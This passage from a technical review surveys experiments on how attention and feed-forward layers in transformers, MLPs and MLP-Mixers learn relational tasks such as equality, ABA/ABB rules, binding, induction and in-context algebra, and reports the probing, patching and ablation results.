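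They added a second number, $b$, to the value and output matrices, because transformers have their own difficulty with unseen tokens. A transformer with large embeddings that learns to answer A with A and B with B does not learn from this to answer D with D, because training changes the value and output matrices mostly in the directions of the tokens it uses, and the vector for D is almost at right angles to those. Adding both numbers also slightly improved GPT-2's predictions on ordinary Wikipedia text. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 64.00 to 60.46 on a small dataset and from 16.83 to 16.40 on a larger one. The change added 288 parameters to a model of 117 million.

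Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) found in *To See the Unseen* that the copying fix is not enough when a prompt contains several unseen tokens. Training pulls the output vectors of all unseen tokens towards the same point, until the network can hardly distinguish them. Their networks generalised reliably only when they combined copying heads with diverse data and with embeddings that they froze or periodically reset. Networks with attention therefore have trouble with unseen tokens too, not only MLPs. Unseen tokens are also an unusually hard test, because language models mostly process familiar tokens in new combinations.

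### What an embedding layer changes

The impossibility proof depends on the one-hot input. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, point out that practitioners normally first pass tokens through an embedding table shared across positions. "CC" then produces the same vector twice and "CD" produces two different vectors, even if neither C nor D appeared in training.

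The proof requires an exchange that turns "CC" into "CD" without changing the training prompts. No such exchange exists after the embedding layer, because the entries of randomly chosen embeddings are all different, so reordering them cannot turn one vector into another. Tokens can still be exchanged before the embedding layer, but exchanging C and D turns "CC" into "DD" and "CD" into "DC", which does not change the label of either prompt.

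Tong and Pehlevan trained an MLP on the same-different task, since a gap in the proof that MLPs fail does not show that they succeed. The MLP had an embedding layer and four hidden layers of width 256. They trained it on half of the symbols, for 10,000 batches of 128 pairs, and tested it on the other half. Its accuracy on the unseen half was well above chance with more than about 2<sup>9</sup> (512) symbols in total, and nearly perfect with more than about 2<sup>12</sup> (4,096). This refutes the general claim that trained MLPs cannot learn equality. The embedding layer is a modest addition that almost any practical network would include.

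How the network does it became clearer a year later, when Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, analysed an MLP with one hidden layer. They first built a solution by hand from four hidden units. Let $s(z)$ be the sum of the entries of a token's vector. For two tokens with vectors $z$ and $z'$, the four units together compute

$$f = |s(z) + s(z')| - \rho\,|s(z) - s(z')|$$

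where $\rho$ is now a positive constant. If the tokens are identical, the second term disappears and $f$ is positive. If they differ, a large $\rho$ usually makes $f$ negative. For random vectors the probability of this is $\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arctan\rho$, which is about 94% for $\rho = 10$ and 99.4% for $\rho = 100$. The second term is the two-unit equality test, $|a-b|$, again.

Training can produce weights of this kind. In the trained networks, the hidden units that favoured "same" gave the two tokens nearly identical weights, and the units that favoured "different" gave them opposite weights. But this happened only when training changed the hidden layer substantially, which Tong and Pehlevan call the rich regime. For that regime they derive an approximate accuracy on unseen symbols of

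$$\frac{1+\Phi(x)}{2}, \qquad x \approx \sqrt{\frac{L(L-1)}{7.42}}$$

where $L$ is the number of training symbols and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With only five symbols the formula gives about 97%, and the length of the vectors makes no difference. In the lazy regime, where the hidden weights barely move from their starting values, the number of symbols needed can grow with the square of the vector length. For vectors with 64 entries that is on the order of 4,000 symbols.

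The derivation for the rich regime is partly heuristic, although simulations matched it closely. It implies that the amount of data an MLP needs to learn equality depends heavily on how it is trained, so a network without attention does not necessarily need the thousands of symbols used in the 2024 experiment.

These results also have some bearing on transformers. Once an attention head has copied one token to another's position, the feed-forward layer there receives both tokens in one vector. The experiments show that such a layer can learn to compare them by gradient descent, but not that it would do so in a transformer, which could also compare the tokens in its query-key scores.

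### Matching points and finding the odd one out

Tong and Pehlevan also compared MLPs with transformers on three tasks adapted from psychology. The inputs are points in the plane instead of tokens, and the answer is the index of one of the points.

- In match-to-sample, the network receives five points evenly spaced around a circle and a query point, and must find the point closest to the query.
- In the sphere oddball task, it receives six points scattered around a random centre, one of which has been moved in a random direction, and must find that one.
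- In the line oddball task, the six points lie along a random line through the origin, except for one that is off the line.

At equal training compute, MLPs beat transformers by a wide margin on the first two tasks and narrowly on the third. MLPs also did better on inputs that differed from the training data. A transformer trained on circles of radius 1 did poorly at match-to-sample on circles of other sizes, while the MLP still did well. On the sphere oddball task, the MLP's score for the odd point rose steadily with the point's distance from the centre. The transformer's score levelled off, and its accuracy fell for oddballs further out than those in training.

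A third type of network had a relational bottleneck, a component that computes relations between the inputs (here, inner products) and passes only these to later layers. For match-to-sample, it passes on the inner product of the query with each of the five points, and choosing the largest solves the task. This network learned the first two tasks with less compute than any of the others. It failed on the line oddball task, because finding a point off a line takes more than a single inner product, but adding two hidden layers after the bottleneck fixed this. Built-in inner products, which attention also has, are therefore a large advantage when they match the relation a task requires, though they can be a handicap on other tasks.

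These tasks are easier for an MLP because their prompts vary so little. In match-to-sample, the five points always appeared in clockwise order during training, so apart from the query, the prompts differed only by one angle of rotation. Training examples can cover that range densely, which lets a network interpolate between them. When Tong and Pehlevan scrambled the order of the points at test time, every network did badly, including the one with the relational bottleneck. The MLP did outperform the transformer, but on prompts of six points in fixed slots.

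### Longer prompts and MLP-Mixers

In in-context regression, the network has to predict $y$ for a new input from examples $(x_i, y_i)$ in the prompt, where $y_i = x_i \cdot \beta$ plus noise. The weights $\beta$ are new in every prompt, so the network has to infer them from the examples. With eight examples and enough compute, MLPs, MLP-Mixers and transformers all came close to the lowest possible error, though transformers did somewhat better with less compute.

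With more examples the plain MLP deteriorated quickly. Beyond 26 it did not learn to use the examples at all, and its error approached that of always answering zero. The transformer stayed near the optimum with some instability, and the MLP-Mixer stayed there consistently. Tong and Pehlevan's version of the Mixer computes

$$h = \max\big(0,\; Z(XW + b^\top) + c\big)$$

where $X$ contains one row for each position. The matrix $W$ transforms every position in the same way and $Z$ then mixes the positions. The Mixer has no attention, so the plain MLP's failure cannot be due simply to the lack of it. A likelier cause is that the plain MLP shares no weights across positions. Each new example brings nine more numbers with their own weights, and the network has to learn the same operation again for each example.

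Longer prompts hurt the plain MLP on some tasks, but its loss stayed nearly flat on in-context classification. In this task, the prompt contains labelled points and the network must label a new point from one of the same clusters. The clusters came from a fixed pool of 2,048. When Tong and Pehlevan drew new clusters for every prompt, no architecture, including the transformer, fully learned the task with 16 or more examples. The plain MLP also needed more clusters in the training data before it stopped memorising labels and began to use the labels given in the prompt. *In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation* (2025) gives theoretical support for the general finding by bounding the error of MLPs in this kind of classification.

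### The ABA/ABB task without attention

Li and Webb extended the comparison to the ABA/ABB task, in which the network must choose its answer from the tokens in the prompt. Before removing attention, they examined how a 12-layer transformer solves the task. By patching, they found that three heads in the first layer determine the rule. At the third token, these heads attend to the identical earlier token, and their outputs are similar for all prompts with the same rule, even when the tokens differ.

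The network then applies the rule at the final position, over several layers. Li and Webb trained linear probes (simple classifiers that read information from the residual stream) on prompts with one rule and tested them on prompts with the other. In layers 0 to 4, the probes tracked which of the last two tokens had role A and which had role B. From layer 7, they tracked which token was the correct answer. Li and Webb describe this change as a rotation of the residual stream that depends on the rule. They did not test whether attention or the feed-forward layers carry out the rotation.

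#### Swapping the role

To compare networks, they needed a test that did not rely on finding particular heads, so they intervened on the role of the third token. In ABA this token has role A, and in ABB it has role B. They averaged the residual stream at the third position over 1,000 ABA prompts to get a vector $\hat e_A$, and over 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same tokens to get $\hat e_B$. On a new ABA prompt they then changed the third position in every layer $\ell$ at once:

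$$z_{3,\ell} \leftarrow z_{3,\ell} - \hat e_{A,\ell} + \hat e_{B,\ell}$$

For ABB prompts, they did the reverse. The tokens stay the same, so a network that represents the rule separately from the tokens should now follow the other rule. The flip rate is the share of 400 test prompts on which the network gives exactly the other rule's answer.

The flip rate depended strongly on the diversity of the training data:

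| What Li and Webb varied | Less diverse | Flip rate | More diverse | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct training prompts | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Tokens in the vocabulary | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | close to 100% |
| Rules, with a vocabulary of 100 | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Tokens restricted to one role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |

The networks with too few training prompts had memorised them and failed on new ones. The other low rates are more informative, because those networks did answer new prompts correctly. For example, when every token has only one role, a network can identify the rule from the third token without comparing it to the others. If that token only ever appears as A, the rule must be ABA. Li and Webb tested for this shortcut by reversing the roles at test time. Networks trained on fully restricted tokens then failed with a vocabulary of 100,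 while those trained on larger vocabularies still succeeded. High accuracy on ordinary test prompts is therefore poor evidence that a network compares tokens, and the flip rate adds information that accuracy does not provide.

The shortcut can also be temporary. With a vocabulary of 50, the 12-layer transformer had a flip rate of 0% when it first reached 95% accuracy, and the flip rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many training steps. A transformer with two layers and half a million parameters took longer to become accurate, but its flip rate was already 96% when it did. Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacked the capacity for the shortcut.

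#### Changing and removing attention

Li and Webb then tested three changes to the transformer that might have made the task harder, each with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. They gave every position its own feed-forward weights. They made the queries, keys and values identical, so a head had to use the same vectors to match tokens and to copy information. And they replaced the inner product in the query-key score with a small neural network of the query and key. The first two variants reached flip rates of 100%, like the standard transformer, and the third averaged about 90% with more variation between runs. The inner product is therefore convenient for comparing tokens, but attention can learn to compare them in other ways.

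The last network has no attention. It sums the 64-dimensional token and position embeddings at each of 16 positions, most of which are padding, and joins the results into one vector of 1,024 numbers. Four residual blocks process this vector, and the network reads its answer from the 64 numbers for the last token of the prompt. It has about 17 million parameters, compared with 94 million for the transformer.

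This whole-prompt MLP reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs. Like the transformer's, its flip rate fell as Li and Webb restricted more tokens to one role. With a vocabulary of 10,000, it answered reversed-role prompts perfectly. These prompts are a demanding test for such a network because a token that has only played A in training has never occurred in second or fifth place, so the first-layer weights for those places have never received it. The MLP still treated such tokens correctly there, presumably because all positions share an embedding table.

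The MLP needed about 40,000 training steps to reach its maximum accuracy, and the transformer about 20,000, which Li and Webb count as a modest advantage for the transformer. But the MLP does roughly one twenty-fifth of the computation per prompt, leaving aside the output layer, because it applies about 17 million weights once, while the transformer applies about 85 million to each of five tokens. Neither network was tuned to minimize compute, but the result fits Tong and Pehlevan's finding that MLPs learn short relational tasks with less compute than transformers.

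#### Binding, and what the experiments leave out

Li and Webb found the same pattern in the entity-attribute binding task, with prompts like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob". At the final token, they subtracted the average vector for questions about the first pair and added the average vector for questions about the second, or the reverse, and counted how often the network's answer flipped to the other entity's attribute. Both the transformer and an MLP with eight blocks reached flip rates of 100%. The transformer's rate was only 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens, and it fell from 100% to 44% when each token could be only an entity or only an attribute.

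Li and Webb interpret the vectors as binding IDs, abstract labels that an entity and its attribute share. But in this task the first pair always occupies positions 1 and 2, and the second always occupies positions 3 and 4, so an abstract label for a pair is hard to distinguish from a record of the pair's position. An MLP could solve the task by comparing the fifth token with the first and third, then copying the token after the match. This method would not work in a prompt with a different layout.

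The flip rate also shows less about the MLP than about the transformer. In the transformer, Li and Webb changed only the third position, so the information about the rule must have been there and attention must have carried it to the end. The MLP's hidden layers have no separate positions, so Li and Webb added the difference between the two averages to the whole hidden vector in every block. A flip shows that the MLP represents the rule independently of the tokens, but not where or how the network compares them. Li and Webb acknowledge that the question of how an MLP implements the mechanism is still open.

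They conclude that the diversity of the data, not the architecture, drives these mechanisms. The experiments support this well for prompts of five tokens. But all of their networks, including the MLP, had a shared embedding table, and the impossibility proof does not apply to MLPs that have one. Training and testing also used the same vocabulary. The MLP had processed about 960,000 prompts by the time its performance stopped improving, and the average token appears almost 400 times in them. The networks had to handle new combinations of familiar tokens, so the results neither test nor contradict the theorem about unseen tokens.

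The small transformers also lack the later heads that large models use to apply a rule to new tokens. Li and Webb suspect that these heads appear only when the rules are more varied and it is less certain which one applies. No one yet knows whether an MLP could develop an equivalent.

### From five tokens to a language model

A language model has to recognise the same relation wherever it occurs in a prompt. A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 499,500 pairs of positions, and a transformer can apply one pair of query and key matrices to all of them. An MLP that takes the whole prompt as input has to learn to compare the first and third tokens separately from the seventh and ninth. In a further regression experiment, Tong and Pehlevan filled short prompts with zeros up to a maximum length. This lets the network accept prompts of different lengths, but it still has to learn the comparison separately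 for each pair of positions. The plain MLP still got worse as the number of examples grew.

The size of the input is another obstacle. GPT-2 Small accepts up to 1,024 tokens and represents each with 768 numbers, for a total of 786,432. If an MLP took all of these as input and its first hidden layer had only 3,072 units, the width of each feed-forward layer in GPT-2 Small, that layer alone would need 2.4 billion weights, about twenty times as many as all of GPT-2 Small. The lower bounds on width for fetching items from a long prompt suggest that a better design of the later layers would not remove this difficulty.

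The amount of training data needed could grow even faster. According to Tong and Pehlevan, any smooth network generalises if it fits its training data and every new input lies close to a training input. In the worst case, the number of examples needed to meet the second condition grows exponentially with input size. The same-different experiments show that an MLP can need far fewer examples when it learns a general comparison, but those inputs contained only two tokens. A plain MLP also gets less training signal from each text. Li and Webb's version makes one prediction per prompt, whereas a transformer trained on 1,000 tokens predicts the next token at every position in a single pass.

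MLP-Mixers avoid several of these problems, and researchers have trained them as language models. *Masked Mixers for Language Generation and Retrieval* (2024) adapts the design to next-token prediction by zeroing all weights that would carry information from later tokens to earlier ones. In *Toeplitz MLP Mixers are Low Complexity, Information-Rich Sequence Models*, Badger and Roland (2026) also make each mixing weight depend only on the distance between two positions, so a pattern learned in one part of the prompt works in another. They trained these networks on text from a set of 10 billion tokens, using prompts of 512 or 1,024 tokens. At equal compute and memory, the networks reached a lower loss than Mamba and Hyena, two other designs that avoid the computation full attention requires, but did not match transformers.

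A layer whose mixing weights stay fixed after training gives the token five places back the same weight whether or not it matches the current one, and more training data cannot change this. The layer can combine both tokens into one vector, where later layers may compare them, but a match cannot change which positions it draws information from. According to the survey of earlier work in *Manifold Projection and Iterative Autoencoder Refinement for Masked Language Modeling* (2026), a Mixer-like network called gMLP performed as well as transformers at filling in missing words. It did worse on tasks that require relating one sentence to another, such as judging whether the first implies the second, until its designers added a small single-head attention module.

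## How small transformers divide the work during training

Researchers train small transformers on artificial tasks to find out how training divides the work between attention and feed-forward layers. This lets them control every token in the data, follow the weights from the first training step, and repeat a run with one component changed.

### A recall task with noise

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, designed a task in which a relation in the prompt competes with a fixed association. Each sequence has 256 characters, most of them random text with the letter statistics of Shakespeare. One character, q, is the trigger. For every sequence, the experimenters draw a new target character. Whenever q occurs, the next token is the target with probability 0.5 and a generic noise token, τ, with probability 0.5. The noise token is the same in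 all sequences. Every sequence ends with q, and the network must predict what comes next. With the targets m and f, two sequences might look like this:

- … q m … q τ … q m … q
- … q τ … q f … q f … q

The network can predict τ from the last token alone, because τ follows q half the time in every sequence. To predict m or f, it has to retrieve what else followed q earlier in the sequence, which an induction head can do. The task adds the noise token τ to a task from *Birth of a Transformer* (2023). τ represents words such as "the", which can always follow "John gave a book to", even when the text has made "Mary" a better answer.

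Chen and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers, each with attention and a feed-forward layer. It correctly gave the noise token τ a probability of about 0.5. They then removed the second feed-forward layer and tested the network on sequences without noise. The probability of the target rose to about 0.98, so that layer had mainly been predicting τ. The attention head in the second layer attended to the places where the target followed q and skipped those where τ did. A network trained without noise attended to every token that followed q, but further training with noise made it skip τ as well.

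This is good evidence that the recall does not need the second feed-forward layer. The first feed-forward layer stayed in place, so the ablation does not show that attention does the recall alone. Muşat and colleagues' induction head without feed-forward layers makes that plausible, though.

### Why the feed-forward layer learns the fixed association first

The network learned to predict τ within very few steps, then slowly formed its induction head. To explain this order, Chen and colleagues analysed a simpler model that adds the outputs of one attention layer and one linear feed-forward layer. All trainable weights start at zero, so attention at first averages evenly over the whole sequence. They calculated the effect of one gradient step on $m$ training sequences, with $N$ possible targets and a noise probability of $\alpha$.

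1. With zero weights, the model gives every token the same probability. The gradient step raises the scores of the tokens that came next in the training sequences.
2. The feed-forward layer always receives the embedding of q, because every sequence ends with q. The next token is τ in a share $\alpha$ of the sequences, and these updates reinforce one another. The remaining updates scatter over $N$ different targets.
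3. The attention layer passes on an average of the whole sequence. Any single token makes up only about $1/N$ of that average, so the same update is weaker by a factor of $N$, and the random content of each sequence adds noise to it.

After the step, τ leads every other token by a margin of about

$$\eta_f\,\alpha \;\text{ from the feed-forward layer}, \qquad \eta_v\,\frac{\alpha}{N} \;\text{ from the attention layer},$$

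where $\eta_f$ and $\eta_v$ are the learning rates. With 65 characters and equal learning rates, the signal from attention is 65 times weaker. The feed-forward estimate becomes reliable after a number of sequences that grows only with the logarithm of $N$, while the attention estimate needs a number on the order of $N$ itself.

A second theorem shows that, once the feed-forward layer predicts τ, the next gradient step with unlimited data gives the highest query-key scores to positions directly after q. Among those positions, it favours targets over τ, but by a smaller margin. Both theorems describe only the first steps of training a simplified model, and a higher learning rate with more data would let attention learn τ too. The theorems therefore give a plausible cause for the order seen in the experiment, but they don't prove that training must follow it.

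Attention can also store the association. When Chen and colleagues trained a network without feed-forward layers, its value matrix held both kinds of information. A matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices ordered by strength, and low-rank truncation keeps only the strongest. The association with τ was among the weak ones. For a simplified case with two targets and a noise probability between 0.2 and 0.4, Chen and colleagues prove that the full matrix predicts τ with probability $\alpha$, while its strongest rank-one part comes to predict the target every time. *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (2024) also found that attention heads can memorise associations, with an accuracy that grows linearly with the number of parameters. The feed-forward layer therefore seems to store the fixed association because it learns it sooner than attention does, not because attention lacks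 the capacity.

The conclusion that attention does the in-context reasoning depends partly on how the terms are defined. Chen and colleagues define in-context reasoning as prediction that depends on several tokens, which may be far apart, and distributional association as prediction that depends only on the last token. A feed-forward layer on its own has access to only one position, so under these definitions it could never reason in context, whatever the experiment found. If a head copies a token to another position and the feed-forward layer there makes the comparison, the prediction still counts as in-context reasoning because it depends on several tokens, although attention has only moved information. Chen and colleagues do note that a distributional association could instead depend on the last token's residual stream, which may contain information about earlier tokens. With that change,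 the two categories would no longer match the two kinds of layer.

The experiment shows only that the feed-forward layer stored the link from q to τ, though either component could have, and that a relation as simple as "what followed q" needed no feed-forward step after the final attention layer.

### Training with frozen parts

Another way to separate the components is to stop one of them from learning. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained Llama-style transformers in which some weights kept their random starting values. One variant froze the feed-forward layers and another froze the query and key matrices. A third, MixiT, replaced the attention weights with fixed random numbers, so each head mixed positions the same way for every prompt.

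| Task | All weights trained | Feed-forward frozen | Queries and keys frozen | Fixed random mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from up to 30 pairs | 100% | 100% | 97% | 11% |
| Repeated induction | 99.99% | 99.9% | 97% | 49% |
| Memorising random pairs | 100% | 19% | 69% | 67% |

The retrieval task is a form of binding in which the prompt lists keys and values, then repeats one key. Repeated induction chains several lookups. In "a d c a d a", the previous a is followed by d, and the earlier d is followed by c, so the answer after two steps is c.

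With fixed mixing, the model retrieved the right value only 11% of the time, no better than picking one of the values in the prompt at random, which would succeed about 13% of the time. Random query and key matrices, however, worked nearly as well as trained ones. The embeddings and value matrices still learn in that variant, so training can adapt the residual stream to the random comparison the head makes. Dong and colleagues inspected a two-layer network of this kind and found an ordinary induction head, with a previous-token head in the first layer. Retrieval therefore requires attention weights that depend on the prompt, but the query and key matrices don't need to be trained.

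Freezing a feed-forward layer is a milder change than removing it, because a frozen layer still computes random nonlinear functions of its input. The 100% in the second column means that retrieval doesn't need a *trained* feed-forward layer.

On the memorisation task, which has 262,144 random associations, the order reverses. Comparing accuracies is somewhat unfair to the network with frozen feed-forward layers, because only half its parameters are trainable. But it also stored the least per trainable parameter, at 1.13 bits, compared with 2.25 for the network with frozen queries and keys and 2.98 for the full transformer. Feed-forward layers appear to do most of the memorising, with some help from trained attention.

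MixiT did well on tasks where the relevant tokens are always in the same places, such as adding ten-digit numbers, which it did without errors. It also did slightly better than the full transformer (92.6% against 90.6%) at classifying the sentiment of restaurant and shop reviews, which hardly depends on how particular words relate. It did worse on educational web text, where its log perplexity was 4.08, compared with 3.05 for the full transformer and 3.16 for the version with frozen queries and keys. Many predictions in ordinary text evidently require attention that depends on the input.

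### Changing the feed-forward layer

*Sparsity Moves Computation* tested whether the task alone determines how attention and feed-forward layers divide the work, or whether the type of feed-forward layer also matters. It used one-layer transformers on three tasks: adding 7 to a three-digit number, adding two numbers modulo 113, and counting how often each token occurs in a prompt of ten. Only the counting task depends on a relation between tokens in the prompt. For example, the answer for the shorter prompt "2 0 3 3 0 0" is "1 3 2 2 3 3".

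The study compared the standard feed-forward layer with two common alternatives, a gated layer and a mixture of experts, and with a combination of the two. A gated layer computes two functions of its input and multiplies the results entry by entry. A mixture of experts splits the layer into smaller networks, four in this study, and a router sends each token to only one of them. All the variants had almost the same number of parameters and learned the addition and counting tasks almost perfectly.

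| Feed-forward layer | Adding 7, feed-forward removed | Adding 7, attention removed | Count readable after attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12% | 32% | 76% |
| Gated | 10% | 31% | 28% |
| Mixture of experts | 44% | 17% | 90% |
| Mixture of gated experts | 42% | 22% | 37% |

With a mixture of experts, attention took over part of the addition. One reason is that each token has only a quarter of the feed-forward capacity. A model with a standard feed-forward layer as narrow as one expert kept 24% accuracy after that layer was removed, twice as much as a model with a full-width layer. The rest of the effect comes from splitting the inputs among experts. A router with random, untrained weights gave 49%, within the variation between runs, so the experts did not need to specialise in any meaningful way. Sending each token to two experts cut the accuracy to 19%.

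The last column of the table is the most relevant to prompt-defined relations. In standard networks, a linear probe on the residual stream between attention and the feed-forward layer read each token's count correctly 76% of the time, so attention had already done much of the counting. In gated networks the probe was right only 28% of the time, and the feed-forward layer did most of the counting. The task, the data and the final accuracy were practically the same in both. Removing the feed-forward layer would not have revealed this difference, because accuracy then fell to between 10% and 12% in all four variants, roughly what guessing achieves.

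A standard network learned to count with 98% accuracy when its attention was frozen during training, and with 97% accuracy when its feed-forward layer was frozen instead. So either component can stay untrained if the other adapts. But when both were trained together, removing attention reduced accuracy to 19%, and removing the feed-forward layer reduced it to 12%. What a component can do in one network is therefore a poor guide to what another network relies on it for.

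Activation patching produced yet another ranking. For the addition task, the study patched activations between inputs that needed different operations at the same digit and counted how often the predicted digit changed. At the tens digit of the standard network, the prediction changed in about 50% of cases when attention was patched and 10% when the feed-forward layer was patched. Yet the feed-forward layer supplied about 60% of the correct digit's logit, the score from which the network calculates that digit's probability. The two measurements are compatible if the feed-forward layer adds a large amount to the score while attention determines which of the competing digits scores highest. A claim that one component "does" the addition would therefore depend on which of these effects the researcher measured.

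### Gathering tokens before matching them

For some relations, the network must collect several tokens before it can compare anything. *Spatial Induction Heads* (Kazemian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with cellular automata, grids of cells that all update by the same local rule. In the simplest version, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible neighbourhoods, so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible rules. The prompt contains the first few steps under one unknown rule, and the network must continue the pattern. The rules used for testing never occurred in training.

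The task is difficult because the prompt is a single line of tokens. In a 6 × 6 grid, each cell's state depends on five cells from the previous step. For cells away from the edges, those five lie 35, 41, 42, 43 and 49 tokens back. An induction head that matches the last few tokens would therefore compare the wrong tokens.

Kazemian and colleagues propose a solution in which the first layer gathers the relevant cells at each position. The second layer then searches the prompt for earlier positions with the same neighbourhood and copies the state that followed. Each position needs the next cell's neighbourhood to predict that cell, and its own neighbourhood so that later positions can match it. In the simplest automaton, the two neighbourhoods overlap, and four cells cover both.

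They built the gathering stage in two ways and trained a network of each kind:

- The dedicated-heads design has one first-layer head for each cell to be gathered and no feed-forward layer there. Each head can write its cell into a separate part of the residual stream.
- The shared-head design has a single first-layer head, which blends all the cells together, and a feed-forward layer that separates them again.

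Both designs predicted almost every cell correctly under deterministic rules they had not seen. Under random rules, they came within 0.005 nats of a predictor that counts past outcomes optimally. Linear probes recovered the neighbourhood where the constructions place it, which is after the first attention layer in the dedicated-heads networks and only after the first feed-forward layer in the shared-head networks.

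Kazemian and colleagues also blocked attention to chosen cells in the trained networks. Accuracy dropped when they hid the neighbourhood cells from the first layer or the matching positions from the second, but hiding the same number of random cells made little difference. This confirms that the predictions depend on both stages, but it doesn't show which component separates or compares the gathered cells, because masking removes information before either component can process it. The evidence for that step comes from the probes, which show that the neighbourhood is available but not that the next layer uses it in that form.

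The proofs for Markov chains showed that a feed-forward layer can replace extra attention heads. In these experiments, training found working solutions both with extra heads and with a feed-forward layer instead. But the designers chose which parts each network had. A language model has many heads and a feed-forward layer in every block, and the experiments don't show which solution it would learn.

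### Relations that follow from several facts

An induction head retrieves an answer that is already in the prompt. Other answers follow only from combining several statements, such as inferring that A ranks above C because A ranks above B and B above C. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, tested whether a two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers would make this kind of inference. Each prompt used a new ranking of seven images, listed which image ranked higher in every neighbouring pair, and included a question about one pair. In training, the question was always about a listed pair.

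The network learned to look up the answer with an induction circuit. It showed no transitive inference when tested on pairs that were not neighbours. It beat chance only on pairs that included the top or bottom image, which need no inference because the top image always wins in the prompt and the bottom image always loses. Geerts and colleagues repeated the experiment with feed-forward layers, and the network still did not generalise transitively.

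The training data mattered more. The attention-only network did learn to infer the order of pairs that were not neighbours when its training questions included such pairs. It also did so after training only on in-context linear regression, in which each prompt defines a new linear function. The regression-trained network had no recognisable induction circuit and spread its attention over many positions. Regression presumably helps because it encourages the network to place every item on a single numerical scale, which makes the order transitive. Attention was therefore sufficient for the inference, and the first network failed because of what its training rewarded.

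Removing attention heads one at a time can hide which ones matter. When Geerts and colleagues did this to the second-layer heads, only one removal reduced accuracy much, and that head barely attended to the right pair. They then kept that head and only one other, and accuracy rose with how strongly the other head attended to the right pair. The heads that attended to the right pair were redundant, so each looked unimportant when removed alone.

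Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, went further and removed all fixed meaning from the tokens. Their prompts are lists of equations such as "pp = d", in which each letter stands for an element of a mathematical group, and the letters are reassigned for each prompt. One such group is addition on a clock with the hours 0, 1 and 2. If a prompt uses k for 0, p for 1 and d for 2, then "pp = d" is true because 1 + 1 = 2, and "pd = k" is true because 1 + 2 brings the clock back to 0.

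A transformer with four layers and eight heads per layer solved these problems almost perfectly, even when neither the equation in question nor its reverse appeared elsewhere in the prompt. It did equally well on groups of eight elements that it had never encountered. Todd and colleagues identified several methods by patching and steering its attention outputs:

- **Copying.** If "pd = k" is already in the prompt, one head in the last layer copies k. Patching this head's output into a prompt where copying was impossible raised the probability of the answer by 0.91 on average, and no other head exceeded 0.08. If only "dp = k" is there, the same head tends to copy from that. In groups where the order of the letters matters, this often gives a wrong answer.
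- **Recognising the identity.** Combining any element with 0 leaves it unchanged, so the answer to "kp =" is p. One head raises the scores of both k and p, and the copying head lowers the score of k, because earlier equations have revealed it to be the identity.
- **Elimination.** The network keeps track of which letters belong to the same group and rules out those that cannot be the answer. For "pd =", the equation "pp = d" excludes d and "pk = p" excludes p, since p never gives the same result with two different partners. Only k is left. Todd and colleagues found a 16-dimensional part of the last attention output that encodes the group's members. When they transferred it between prompts, the network gave the expected new answer 99.8% of the time.

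The network was much worse at chaining equations, reaching about 60% accuracy on prompts of 50 equations. Its skills appeared in a regular order during training. It first learned which letters belong together, then how to copy. After that it improved at identity and elimination in parallel, and it learned chaining last.

Identity recognition and elimination are the clearest examples in these studies of attention heads taking part in more than lookup. However, the interventions act on attention outputs, mostly those of the last layer. By then the residual stream has passed through three feed-forward layers, any of which may have helped work out, for instance, that k is the identity. The experiments therefore show where the decisive information reaches the final position, but not which layers computed it.

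### From small transformers to language models

Chen and colleagues checked their account on Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from many stages of training. One test used 100 sentences like "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is the name that occurs only once. Another used the prompt "Madrid is located in". From about step 10 to step 1,000 of training, the 1-billion-parameter model consistently completed the sentences about names with "the". It began to prefer the right name after about 2,000 steps. The generic token also came first in the small transformer.

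They then applied low-rank truncation to some of the feed-forward weights. After 14,000 training steps, this changed how probable the right answer was relative to "the":

| Prompt | Full model | After truncation |
|---|---|---|
| The name that occurs only once | 2.3 times as probable | 12.3 times as probable |
| "Madrid is located in" | 0.16 times as probable | 11.3 times as probable |

The names test involves a relation defined in the prompt, and it supports the view that feed-forward layers promote generic words in competition with the answer from the prompt. The Madrid test does not involve such a relation, because the model has to know from training that Madrid is in Spain. Chen and colleagues count it as in-context reasoning because the answer combines a subject and a relation from the prompt. In this test, truncation lowered the probability of "the" from 50% to 3% and raised that of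 "Spain" from 8% to 30%, so most of the change in the ratio came from suppressing "the". If the same is true in the names test, the higher ratio there is compatible with almost any account of how the model found "Mary". Also, "the" is not really an error in the Madrid test, since the full model continued with "the north of Spain", which is grammatical although Madrid is not in the north.

Results on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, were mixed. With one worked example in the prompt, truncation raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3 from 56.0% to 66.1% and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 44.7% to 46.1%. With the usual eight examples, Phi-3 fell from 82.7% to 82.3% and Llama from 56.0% to 53.8%. The discarded weights probably hold something useful as well as distracting associations, because removing distractions alone should not lower accuracy when the prompt contains more to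 reason from.

Results from small transformers may also not apply to large language models for more general reasons. A small transformer trained on one task can devote every component to it, while a language model has to learn each relation alongside thousands of other patterns. Size can also change the course of learning. Li and Webb's 12-layer transformer temporarily relied on a shortcut on the ABA/ABB task that their two-layer version largely skipped. *Sparsity Moves Computation* explicitly does not claim that its figures carry over to large models, since deeper networks can also shift work between layers. Given its results, even a perfect analysis of a small network with standard feed-forward layers might describe the wrong division of labour for Llama models, which use gated feed-forward layers, and for some other large models, which use mixtures of experts.

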